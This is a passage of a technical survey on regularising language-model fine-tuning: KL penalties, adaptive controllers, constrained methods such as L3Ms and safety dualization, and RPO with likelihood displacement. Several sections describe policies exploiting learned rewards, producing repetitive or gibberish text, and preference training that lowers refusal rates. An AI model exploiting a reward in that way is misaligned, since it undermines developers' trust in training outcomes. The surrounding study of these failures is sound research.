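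Much of this gain comes from allowing more divergence. In the political example, scores of 0 and 3 at $\beta = 1$ produce exactly the same policy as the honest scores at $\beta = 1/3$. In the wine example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold method gives answer a the full reward and the others none. This raises expected reward from 0.847 to 0.916 and divergence from 0.157 to 0.362 nats. Honest rewards with $\beta$ lowered to about 0.28 would give an expected reward of 0.923 at the same divergence. Wang and colleagues reply that their threshold varies by prompt, which in effect gives each prompt its own reward strength. This helps when the base model is severely biased on some prompts and unbiased on others. It also assumes that the user's reward is right, since the method would exaggerate any mistake in it.

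The summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues may contain a real case of a policy inheriting inaccuracy from the supervised model it started from. RL that started from the pretrained model produced summaries made mostly of sentences copied from the source, and 26 of the 30 that the researchers checked on one dataset were accurate. RL that started from a model fitted to human-written summaries copied far less, but only 11 of 30 were accurate, not much better than the supervised model's 8. Raters preferred the copied summaries 80% of the time, perhaps partly because copying is easy to check, so their preference is weaker evidence than the accuracy count.

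The model's answers also become less varied, despite the Bayesian argument that the penalty prevents collapse. At InstructGPT's $\beta$, even a slight preference for one answer produces a narrow target like the one described in the previous section, and equally rewarded answers remain as unequal in probability as they were under the reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to counter both effects. They pick a good answer $z$ as an anchor and give every answer $y$ above a quality threshold the reward $r(z) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. In the closed-form solution, the last term cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all answers above the threshold become equally likely. This restores variety by removing the reference's influence among good answers, which also discards any information in how often the experts gave each one.

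### Pipelines without the penalty

KL-penalised RL was still among the most common approaches to alignment in May 2026, according to Monteiro Paes and colleagues. However, some developers have removed the penalty when training models to reason. A prominent example is DAPO, a training recipe that Yu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Its reward comes from a rule that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Yu and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

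The choice makes sense because the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward is reliable, and a rule that checks answers has fewer errors to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. This argument doesn't apply to tasks such as giving advice or writing stories, where the reward is still learned from preferences. A correctness check also doesn't protect abilities that it never tests.

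Kimi K2, a model that Moonshot AI described in a 2025 report, handles that second problem much as InstructGPT did. Its developers selected high-quality examples by hand and added a loss on them to the RL objective, to prevent forgetting and overfitting to the RL tasks. InstructGPT's extra loss used general pretraining text instead, so it didn't train the model directly on good answers as Kimi K2's does. Kimi K2's RL objective also penalises movement away from the previous round's policy rather than from a fixed supervised model.

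Besides the KL penalty towards the supervised model, InstructGPT used PPO's clipping, which discourages the policy from moving far from its own latest version. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set fraction, relative to the policy that generated the sample, changing it further in the same direction brings no extra benefit. InstructGPT set this fraction at 20%. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how the two restraints interact. It replaces both with a single regulariser, which turns the objective into a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, and reports better results than standard RL from human feedback on a range of benchmarks.

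*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength within an answer, multiplying each token's penalty by a measure of how certain the original model was at that point. The policy therefore faces nearly the full penalty for deviating where the original model was certain, and can explore more freely elsewhere. This beat the standard penalty on addition problems with more digits than the model had previously been trained on. However, addition is a narrow test, and the method does not help where the original model is confidently wrong.

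### Staying close without a penalty

RL may also keep a policy near its starting point without an explicit penalty, as *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues. RL learns only from answers that the current policy samples, so it almost never reinforces an answer that the policy rarely gives. Supervised training, by contrast, can pull the policy towards an outside expert's answer, however unlikely the policy was to give it.

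The difference is easy to compute when answers are either right or wrong. Of all the policies that are always right, the one closest to the starting policy in reverse KL keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. If the starting model succeeds 25% of the time, that policy is $-\log 0.25$, or 1.39 nats, away. A policy that always gives one particular expert solution is also always right, but if the starting model assigned that solution a probability of one in a million, the policy is 13.8 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest policy that is always right.

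They tested the idea by training a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on a pick-and-place task. The RL runs had no explicit KL penalty. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised training did. The forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted how much of those abilities the model lost. It accounted for about 96% of the variation in a small image-classification problem and about 71% in the language models.

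In the image problem they also built a set of correct labels that required the least possible divergence. Supervised training on these labels forgot even less than RL. How well a model keeps its old abilities therefore depends on the distribution that training aims at, and RL happens to aim at a nearby one. A developer could get the same benefit from demonstrations by choosing those that already have fairly high probability under the model.

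InstructGPT doesn't fit this theory well. Its PPO stage sampled from the policy and used a KL penalty, yet the model ended below the supervised baseline on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. The comparison is confounded because PPO started from a supervised model and added its own changes to those from supervised training. Importantly, though, InstructGPT also used a learned reward with graded scores, which a policy can keep raising by changing further, whereas under right-or-wrong scoring a policy that is always right has nothing more to gain. Ziegler and colleagues' policy, trained without a penalty, also learned from its own samples and still ended up producing gibberish.

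## L3Ms and dual methods: setting the strength of the constraint

InstructGPT's developers chose a penalty weight $\beta$ and accepted whatever divergence resulted. A developer can instead set a limit on the divergence and let an algorithm find the weight that meets it. Lagrangian duality, in which $\beta$ is the multiplier on the divergence constraint, supplies such an algorithm.

### The dual problem

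Take a single prompt and a limit $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon$. The dual function is the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach at a given price:

$$g(\beta) = \max_\pi \Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r] - \beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \epsilon\big)\Big\} = \beta\log Z(\beta) + \beta\epsilon.$$

The second expression comes from the closed-form solution, whose normalising constant $Z$ depends on $\beta$. For any policy within the limit, the term in round brackets is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the policy's expected reward. Therefore, for every $\beta \ge 0$, $g(\beta)$ is an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy within the limit. The dual problem is to find the $\beta \ge 0$ that makes this bound as low as possible. Because the original problem is convex and the reference policy lies strictly inside the limit, the lowest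 bound equals the best achievable expected reward, a property called strong duality.

In the wine example with a limit of 0.157 nats, the bound is 1.015 at $\beta = 2$, 0.847 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.937 at $\beta = 0.1$. The minimum is at $\beta = 0.5$, where the bound equals the expected reward of the optimal policy for that $\beta$.

The slope of the dual function is the unused part of the limit, $\epsilon - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy at price $\beta$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives the update

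$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \beta + \eta\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \epsilon]\big).$$

The multiplier $\beta$ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is within it. If $\beta$ starts at 0.1 and the step size $\eta$ is 1, the best policy is 0.758 nats from the reference, which is 0.601 over the limit, so $\beta$ rises to 0.701. The best policy is then only 0.089 nats away, so $\beta$ falls to 0.633, then 0.582, and on towards 0.5. With a limit of 0.9 nats, which no sensible policy here would reach, $\beta$ would fall to zero. At the solution, $\beta$ is positive only if the limit binds, a condition known as complementary slackness.

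### The adaptive KL controller

Each step of this update needs the best policy for the current price, which for a language model means a full training run. Ziegler and colleagues used a cheaper version that adjusts $\beta$ during a single run:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

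The controller moves $\beta$ in the same direction as the dual update does. It multiplies $\beta$ instead of adding to it, which keeps $\beta$ positive, and clipping limits each change to 2%, so halving $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates. More importantly, the controller measures the divergence of a partly trained policy, whereas the dual update uses the best policy for the current $\beta$. The policy and $\beta$ change together, and they are not guaranteed to converge.

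Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. The value of $\beta$ determines the divergence at the exact optimum, so these differences are a further sign that training did not reach that optimum.

A controller can also react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with adaptive control started at $\beta = 0.05$, and its reward began to fall midway through training. The policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term dominated the reward. Adaptive control also still requires some trial and error to set the starting coefficient. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched for a value between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded runs that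 ended above a KL of 20, because larger divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, so it has no running estimate of the divergence that a controller could use to adjust $\beta$. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead describes a way to vary $\beta$ for each preference pair. In the closed form, the optimal policy with penalty coefficient $\beta/\lambda$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\lambda$, so the method can estimate the policy at nearby values of $\beta$ from outputs that DPO already computes. It does not adjust $\beta$ to meet a stated limit on the divergence.

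### L3Ms: imitation as the objective

The controller limits distance from the reference and maximises reward. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, a paper later published at ICLR 2025, reverse these roles. They minimise the loss on demonstrations and require each of $k$ rewards to reach a threshold on average:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r_i(x,y)] \ge b_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,k.$$

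Since the demonstration loss is the forward KL from the experts plus a constant, minimising it subject to the constraints means finding the policy closest to the experts among those that meet the thresholds. (Dhillon and colleagues divide each answer's loss by its length, which changes the weight of long answers relative to short ones.) Training doesn't require a frozen supervised model, which saves memory and time.

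For a single prompt and one reward, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_E(y)}{1 + \lambda\,(b - r(y))},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price on the threshold. In the wine example, a threshold of 0.847 requires a $\lambda$ of about 2.49 and gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.726, 0.242 and 0.032. The KL-limited policy with the same expected reward gives them 0.715, 0.263 and 0.022. The reversed problem keeps more of the hot-water answer, as the mass-covering behaviour of forward KL would suggest.

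Forward KL gives weaker protection against bad answers that no expert wrote. Suppose that experts never recommend petrol and the reward model wrongly scores it at 3. Recommending petrol raises the demonstration loss only by taking probability away from the experts' answers. The model can then reach the reward threshold with the smallest increase in loss by recommending petrol 5.6% of the time. This raises the loss by 0.067 nats, compared with 0.178 nats without petrol. In practice, the risk is reduced because training can reinforce only answers that the model samples, and it may never sample a petrol answer. Training also puts less weight on the reward once the average passes the threshold, whereas ordinary reward maximisation keeps pushing the reward up.

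Choosing the threshold is a separate question. Dhillon and colleagues describe how Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the reward values beyond which a model's performance gets worse and constrained the average rewards to stay near those values.

### The barrier method

Dhillon and colleagues found that learning the Lagrange multipliers with a dual update was extremely sensitive to the learning rate. They use a logarithmic barrier instead. Let $C_i = b_i - \mathbb E_\pi[r_i]$, which is negative when the policy exceeds threshold $i$. The barrier adds $-\mu\log(-C_i)$ to the loss, averaged over the constraints, and this term rises as the slack $-C_i$ shrinks. The logarithm is undefined when the slack is zero or negative, so they replace the barrier term with a straight line of slope $1/\mu$ in $C_i$ wherever the slack is below $\mu^2$.

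Differentiating the barrier gives the price that it implies for each constraint:

$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{\mu}{k\,\max(-C_i,\,\mu^2)}.$$

With one constraint and $\mu = 0.01$, the constraint's multiplier is 0.02 when the slack is 0.5, 0.1 when the slack is 0.1, and 100 when the policy misses the threshold. As training gradually lowers $\mu$, the multiplier falls towards zero if the policy meets the threshold comfortably and keeps rising if the policy misses it. The multiplier depends only on the current slack and the schedule for $\mu$, so it needs no learning rate of its own.

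In theory, the developer should minimise the whole loss at each value of $\mu$ before lowering $\mu$. Dhillon and colleagues instead took a single step at each value, as $\mu$ fell from 1 to $10^{-6}$ during one pass through about 340,000 examples. Each step used either the demonstrations or the constraints, chosen by a coin flip. They also clipped the two kinds of gradient separately, so that a very large weight on a constraint could not cause a very large step. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee of convergence for this problem.

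### What the L3M experiments found

All the experiments fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on instructional conversations. One set constrained the average length of answers. Ordinary supervised training gave answers of 121.6 tokens on average and a demonstration loss of 0.805 per token. With a required range of 50 to 75 tokens, the average fell to 64.4 and the loss was 0.807. Every model met its required range, even when that range was only 12.5 tokens wide, and no loss exceeded 0.811.

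In a harder test, Dhillon and colleagues set thresholds for helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by two learned reward models that tend to disagree. They compared the barrier method with their own implementation of minimax training, which updates the policy and the Lagrange multipliers together. Both methods met the thresholds. With both thresholds at 3, the loss was 0.814 for the barrier method and 0.822 for minimax training, which had overshot the thresholds and fit the demonstrations less well as a result. In the other two comparisons, the barrier method's loss was lower by 0.004 and 0.005.

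These differences between single models are small, and are large only compared with how much the constraints worsened the result from the 0.805 reached by supervised training alone. The experiment used the same reward models for training and scoring, so it shows that L3Ms meet the stated thresholds, but not that people would find the answers more helpful or less harmful.

A threshold on the average score also does little to limit the worst answers, because a model can reach a harmlessness target by making most answers very safe and leaving a few dangerous. Dhillon and colleagues note that a developer can instead limit how often answers score below a threshold. The same method can enforce this limit if the reward is 1 for an answer above the threshold and 0 for any other.

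### When some demonstrations are harmful

Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the same problem in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*. Their method, AWARE, minimises the loss on demonstrations subject to a limit on average misalignment, which a separate language model scores. They replace the limit with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ but describe no update to adjust $\lambda$ so that the limit is met, so training doesn't enforce the limit.

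Instead, AWARE varies the balance between imitation and alignment for each prompt. The model generates four answers, and the scoring model rates them. If the ratings are high and consistent, training mostly imitates the demonstration. Low or inconsistent ratings shift the weight towards reinforcing the better-rated answers, and if all four are bad, a refusal replaces the demonstration. (The published formula for the balance is probably misprinted. At the reported settings it never gives a positive weight to alignment, whatever the ratings.)

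This flexibility matters because Bhatt and colleagues added harmful examples to the demonstrations. When 10% of the examples were harmful, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 92.5% of test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.7% after AWARE, and 52.3% after a rival method that keeps the model close to an already aligned one. With no harmful examples in the data, staying close to the aligned model was safer, with 18.5% harmful answers against 22.3% for AWARE, although AWARE scored higher on factual quality.

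Fixed weights did worse than the varying balance. Harmful behaviour persisted with $\lambda = 0.1$, and training became unstable with $\lambda = 10$. This is evidence against a fixed weight, but Bhatt and colleagues did not compare their method with a weight adjusted to meet a limit. A rate of 33.7% would be unacceptable in most products, and without an enforced limit the developer learns the rate only after training.

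### Limits on a second reward

Most dual methods for language models enforce a limit on a second reward. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) maximises helpfulness minus a KL penalty and requires safety to improve on the reference model by a margin $b$. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem. In both papers, the penalty weight $\beta$ is fixed in advance and the algorithm sets only the weight on safety, and neither method limits the distance from the experts.

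| Method | What training optimises | What the limit applies to | Distance from demonstrations or reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive KL controller | Reward | KL from the reference | Steered to a target |
| L3Ms | Demonstration loss | One or more average rewards | Minimised |
| AWARE | Demonstration loss | Average misalignment, not enforced | Minimised |
| One-shot and iterative dual methods | Reward minus KL penalty | Improvement in other rewards | Penalised at a fixed $\beta$ |

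Here $g$ is the safety score, and $h(y) = g(y) - \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] - b$ is how far an answer's score exceeds the required average. For a given multiplier $\lambda$ on the safety constraint, the best policy has the same closed form as before, with $r(y) + \lambda h(y)$ in place of $r(y)$. The dual function is $\beta\log Z$ for this combined reward, averaged over prompts.

In the wine example, let safety for the shirt be 0 for home treatment, 1 for the dry cleaner and −1 for hot water. Average safety is 0.35 under the reference, and maximising reward at $\beta = 0.5$ lowers it to 0.242. To keep it at 0.35, the Lagrange multiplier on safety must be about 0.226. The probabilities of a, b and c then become 0.626, 0.362 and 0.012, and the expected reward is 0.807, compared with 0.847 without the constraint. The KL from the reference also falls, from 0.157 to 0.102 nats, but this is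 a side effect, and a different safety score could have increased it.

### Why joint updates can fail to converge

The usual way to solve such a problem is to improve the policy a little, adjust the constraint's multiplier a little, and repeat. Huang and colleagues point out that this primal-dual iteration may not converge even though the problem is convex in the space of policies. For example, consider a game with payoff $xy$, where one player changes $x$ to lower the payoff and the other changes $y$ to raise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but if both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, their distance from it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. They spiral outwards because each player responds to where the other was before the step.

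The KL penalty adds curvature that this game lacks, which should dampen the spiral. But a language model's training problem is not convex in the network's weights, so convexity in the space of policies guarantees nothing about actual training.

Huang and colleagues avoid the iteration by finding the Lagrange multiplier before any training. The dual function is an average over the reference model's answers, so they sample answers from that model, score them, and minimise the function numerically. This is a small convex problem with one variable per constraint. They then run ordinary preference training once, on the combined reward $r + \lambda^* g$, where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier they found. A second version replaces the reward models with the implicit rewards of models trained with DPO. It did slightly worse, mainly because those implicit rewards were inaccurate.

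They tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and safety. With 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the calculation predicted the trained models' safety gains well. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate of the Lagrange multiplier, but with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt the estimate tended to be too high, especially for large margins. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the method produced safer answers at any given level of helpfulness than the alternatives tested, including a model trained with primal-dual PPO.

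### What a network cannot represent

The one-shot price is correct for the ideal policy, but a network may be unable to represent that policy. Zhang and colleagues, who include three of the one-shot method's developers, therefore return to iteration in a more careful form. They train the policy for the current price, measure its safety, adjust the price and train again:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] - b\big)\big).$$

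The dual problem stays convex even when the policy is a neural network, because the dual function is a maximum of straight lines in $\lambda$. If each round of training finds the best network for the current $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ converges to its optimal value.

The resulting policy can still differ from the true solution. Zhang and colleagues assume that for every possible policy there is a network within $\nu$ of it on every prompt, both in its probabilities and in its KL from the reference. They prove that the optimal dual value for networks differs from the best value over all policies by at most an amount proportional to $\nu$. The policy's errors in the objective and in the constraint are at most of order $\sqrt\nu$, so making the bound on the constraint error ten times smaller requires a $\nu$ a hundred times smaller.

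The bounds also grow with the optimal Lagrange multipliers, so the guarantee is weaker for a demanding constraint. Nobody has measured $\nu$ for a real language model. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should be small because large networks can approximate almost any function, but that doesn't mean training will find the right weights. The main theorems assume that training finds them, and an appendix covers noisy and approximate updates.

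In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments, the iterative method started from the one-shot multiplier and ran one pass of DPO per round. The targets were safety gains of 3 to 9 points. The one-shot method tended to fall short of the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones, while the iterative method stayed closer to all of them and was more helpful at the same level of safety. At a target of 5, the iterative method also produced fewer answers with safety scores below −20, although a constraint on average safety doesn't rule such answers out.

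On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Zhang and colleagues set 14 combinations of targets for harmlessness and humour. The trained models generally met both targets. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when both targets were 0.2 and fell by 0.02 when both were 1.0. As with L3Ms, these scores came from the reward models used in training.

A developer could use the one-shot calculation to set a KL budget too, as the wine calculation did for three answers, since $\beta\log Z(\beta) + \beta\epsilon$ also depends only on the reference's answers. But the resulting $\beta$ would be right only for an ideal optimiser, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO diverge from the reference more than necessary for the reward they achieve. The developer would still have to measure the divergence during training and adjust $\beta$.

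## Regularized Preference Optimization: adding an imitation loss to DPO

DPO's loss depends only on how strongly the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the reference. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both answers less likely and shifting probability to answers that no annotator has judged. To counter this, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) adds an imitation loss to the DPO loss, namely the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answers.

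### What the DPO loss leaves open

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, proposed RPO and illustrate the problem with three answers that have the same rewards and reference probabilities as a, b and c in the wine example. Suppose the dataset holds a single comparison, in which an annotator preferred home treatment (a) to the dry cleaner (b). The reference gives a and b equal probability, so the DPO loss reduces to

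$$\log\!\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

This is zero whenever $\pi(b) = 0$ and $\pi(a)$ is positive, no matter how the policy splits the probability between a and c. One solution gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the policy recommends hot water half the time. RPO also rewards a high $\log\pi(a)$, which leaves (1, 0, 0) as the only solution.

The KL penalty behind DPO doesn't rule out the bad solution. A single comparison that prefers a to b fits best when a's reward is infinitely higher than b's. That gap overwhelms the penalty for any $\beta$, and the comparison contains no information about c's reward.

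However, training may not reach a solution that the loss permits. If each answer had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise a's score, lower b's and leave c's unchanged. The policy would then move from the reference to (1, 0, 0) without any imitation term. The problem arises in real models because the answers share weights, so an update that pushes the scores of a and b apart also changes the probability of c.

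### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers while the preference loss improves. The displacement is called benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

To isolate the cause, they trained models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They first trained each model on the preferred words with SFT, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe",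 "No" and "Never" gained. Some displacement was harmless, such as a shift from "Yes" to the same word with a space in front. Researchers had previously attributed the effect to long answers, large datasets or the initial SFT stage, but it appeared with one prompt and one-word answers, and also without SFT.

Their explanation rests on how a language model scores words. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector and scores each word by the dot product of that vector with the word's own vector. In a one-dimensional example, the word vectors are −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". Raising "No" relative to "Never" requires a higher hidden value, which favors "Yes" most. If the hidden value moves from −1 to +1, "No" goes from 0.37 times as likely as "Never" to 2.7 times as likely, so the DPO loss falls. But the probability of "No" also falls, from 26% to 11%, while that of "Yes"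 rises from 4% to 84%.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in groups with low scores it rose. Simpler measures of similarity, such as the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the effect.

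The most worrying result is that DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests more often made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models each generate two answers to every request, and counted a refusal as better than compliance. The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of requests, and a reward model picked the preferred one in those cases. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out requests. The training had no competing goal of helpfulness that could explain the drop.

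Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers prevented the fall in refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised them more. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more. A separate dataset, with answers from various models and labels from human raters, caused no displacement. An imitation term therefore treats a problem that better pairs might avoid, although discarding at least 85% of the comparisons loses a lot of data.

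Displacement doesn't always need correcting. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO and related methods have often improved general instruction following, which suggests that much of the lost probability goes to answers of similar quality. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) trace displacement, excessive length and loss of variety to specific combinations of design choices.

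### Deriving RPO from a worst-case reward model

Liu and colleagues derive the imitation term differently, starting from the uncertainty that comparisons leave about the reward of many answers. They look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward model consistent with the data.

For a single prompt, let $\mathcal L_{\text R}(r)$ be the loss of reward model $r$ on the recorded comparisons. The problem is

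$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal L_{\text R}(r)\Big\}.$$

The adversarial minimisation over $r$ lowers the rewards of the answers that the policy favours, while $\mathcal L_{\text R}$ penalises rewards that contradict the comparisons. The weight $\eta$ sets how much misfit to the comparisons is allowed. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, the objective measures the policy's reward relative to that of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$.

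In the three-answer example, suppose the baseline always gives answer a and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a policy gives a and c half the time each, the adversary can set c's reward to 0 and a's to 1. No comparison involves c, so this doesn't worsen the fit to the preference data, and the policy's expected reward is 0.5 below the baseline's. A policy that always gives a matches the baseline whatever rewards the adversary chooses.

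Solving for the policy first and the adversary second would be impractical with a language model. Liu and colleagues show that the max and min can be swapped if the set of reward models is compact and the objective is convex, or close enough to convex, in $r$. The objective is concave in the policy, and the strictly convex KL penalty gives each reward model a unique best policy. The best policy for the reward model that solves the min–max problem therefore also solves the original max–min problem.

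**Solving for the policy.** With $r$ fixed, the inner problem is the familiar one of maximising reward minus a KL penalty. Its best value is $\beta\log Z_r$, where $Z_r$ is the normalising constant for reward $r$, which leaves

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\Big(\beta\log Z_r - \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(y)]\Big) + \mathcal L_{\text R}(r)\Big\}.$$

**Writing the reward as a policy.** DPO's substitution gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z_r$, where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$. Inserting this into the bracket cancels $\beta\log Z_r$. The reference probabilities contribute only a constant, and the reward model's loss turns into the DPO loss. What remains is

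$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The last term is the SFT loss on answers from the baseline policy. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used the preferred answers in the comparisons as the baseline answers. DPO already computes the log-probabilities of these answers, so the extra term adds almost no computation.

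### Size and direction of the gradient

A developer who sees preferred answers losing probability might try a larger $\beta$, since $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big),$$

where $w$ is the weight that shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair. Changing $\beta$ changes $\beta w$, and with it the size of the step. The direction is still the winner's gradient minus the loser's. Over a whole dataset, $\beta$ also changes how much each pair counts, but every pair still contributes only a difference. With the imitation term on the preferred answer, the gradient becomes

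$$-\beta\,\big((w+\eta)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - w\,\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big).$$

The pull towards the winner is now stronger than the push away from the loser. When the two answers share much of their content, as two refusals do, the contrastive parts nearly cancel, and the extra $\eta$ can determine whether the shared content becomes more or less likely. $\eta$ stays constant as $w$ approaches zero during training. With $\eta = 0.005$, the value Liu and colleagues used, the imitation part becomes larger than the contrastive part once the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by about 5.3.

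Such a small weight can still change the solution because putting probability on unjudged answers does not lower the DPO loss. In the three-answer example, with any positive $\eta$, the optimum puts zero probability on hot water. It also puts zero probability on the dry cleaner, a good answer that experts gave 45% of the time, so the imitation term does not preserve variety.

### The guarantee and its coverage assumption

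Liu and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons the policy does nearly as well as any competing policy $\pi$ that the data cover. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and $R$, and a set of reward models that contains the true reward $r^*$. Write $\Delta_r(y,y') = r(y) - r(y')$ for a difference in reward. The coverage coefficient of $\pi$ is

$$C = \max\left\{0,\;\sup_r \frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_{r^*}(y,y') - \Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}(y,y') - \Delta_r(y,y'))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

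It measures how badly a reward model can undervalue the competing policy, relative to the baseline, while remaining accurate on the recorded pairs. With $N$ comparisons and suitable settings, the RPO policy's expected true reward falls short of the competitor's by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}$$

with high probability, where $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the set of reward models.

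The data need to cover only the comparison policy and need not include bad answers. With one comparison between a and b, and a as the baseline, the policy that always gives a has $C = 0$. Suppose, though, that c, hot water, were the best remedy. A reward model could be exactly right about a and b and still undervalue c, which would make the denominator of $C$ zero and its numerator positive. Any policy that sometimes gives c would then have an infinite $C$, and the guarantee would not help the developer find out that c is best.

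As a practical assurance the bound is weak, since it grows with the square of $e^R$. For $R = 5$, even with $C$ and $\iota$ equal to 1 and no KL term, a guarantee of coming within one point of the competitor requires about 750 million comparisons. The theory is more useful for its account of what the imitation term does. It sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the weight on imitation, $\eta\beta$, shrinks like $1/N$ as comparisons accumulate. (The developers of χPO claim that DPO with an SFT term is nevertheless provably suboptimal.)

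### Zephyr and Llama 3

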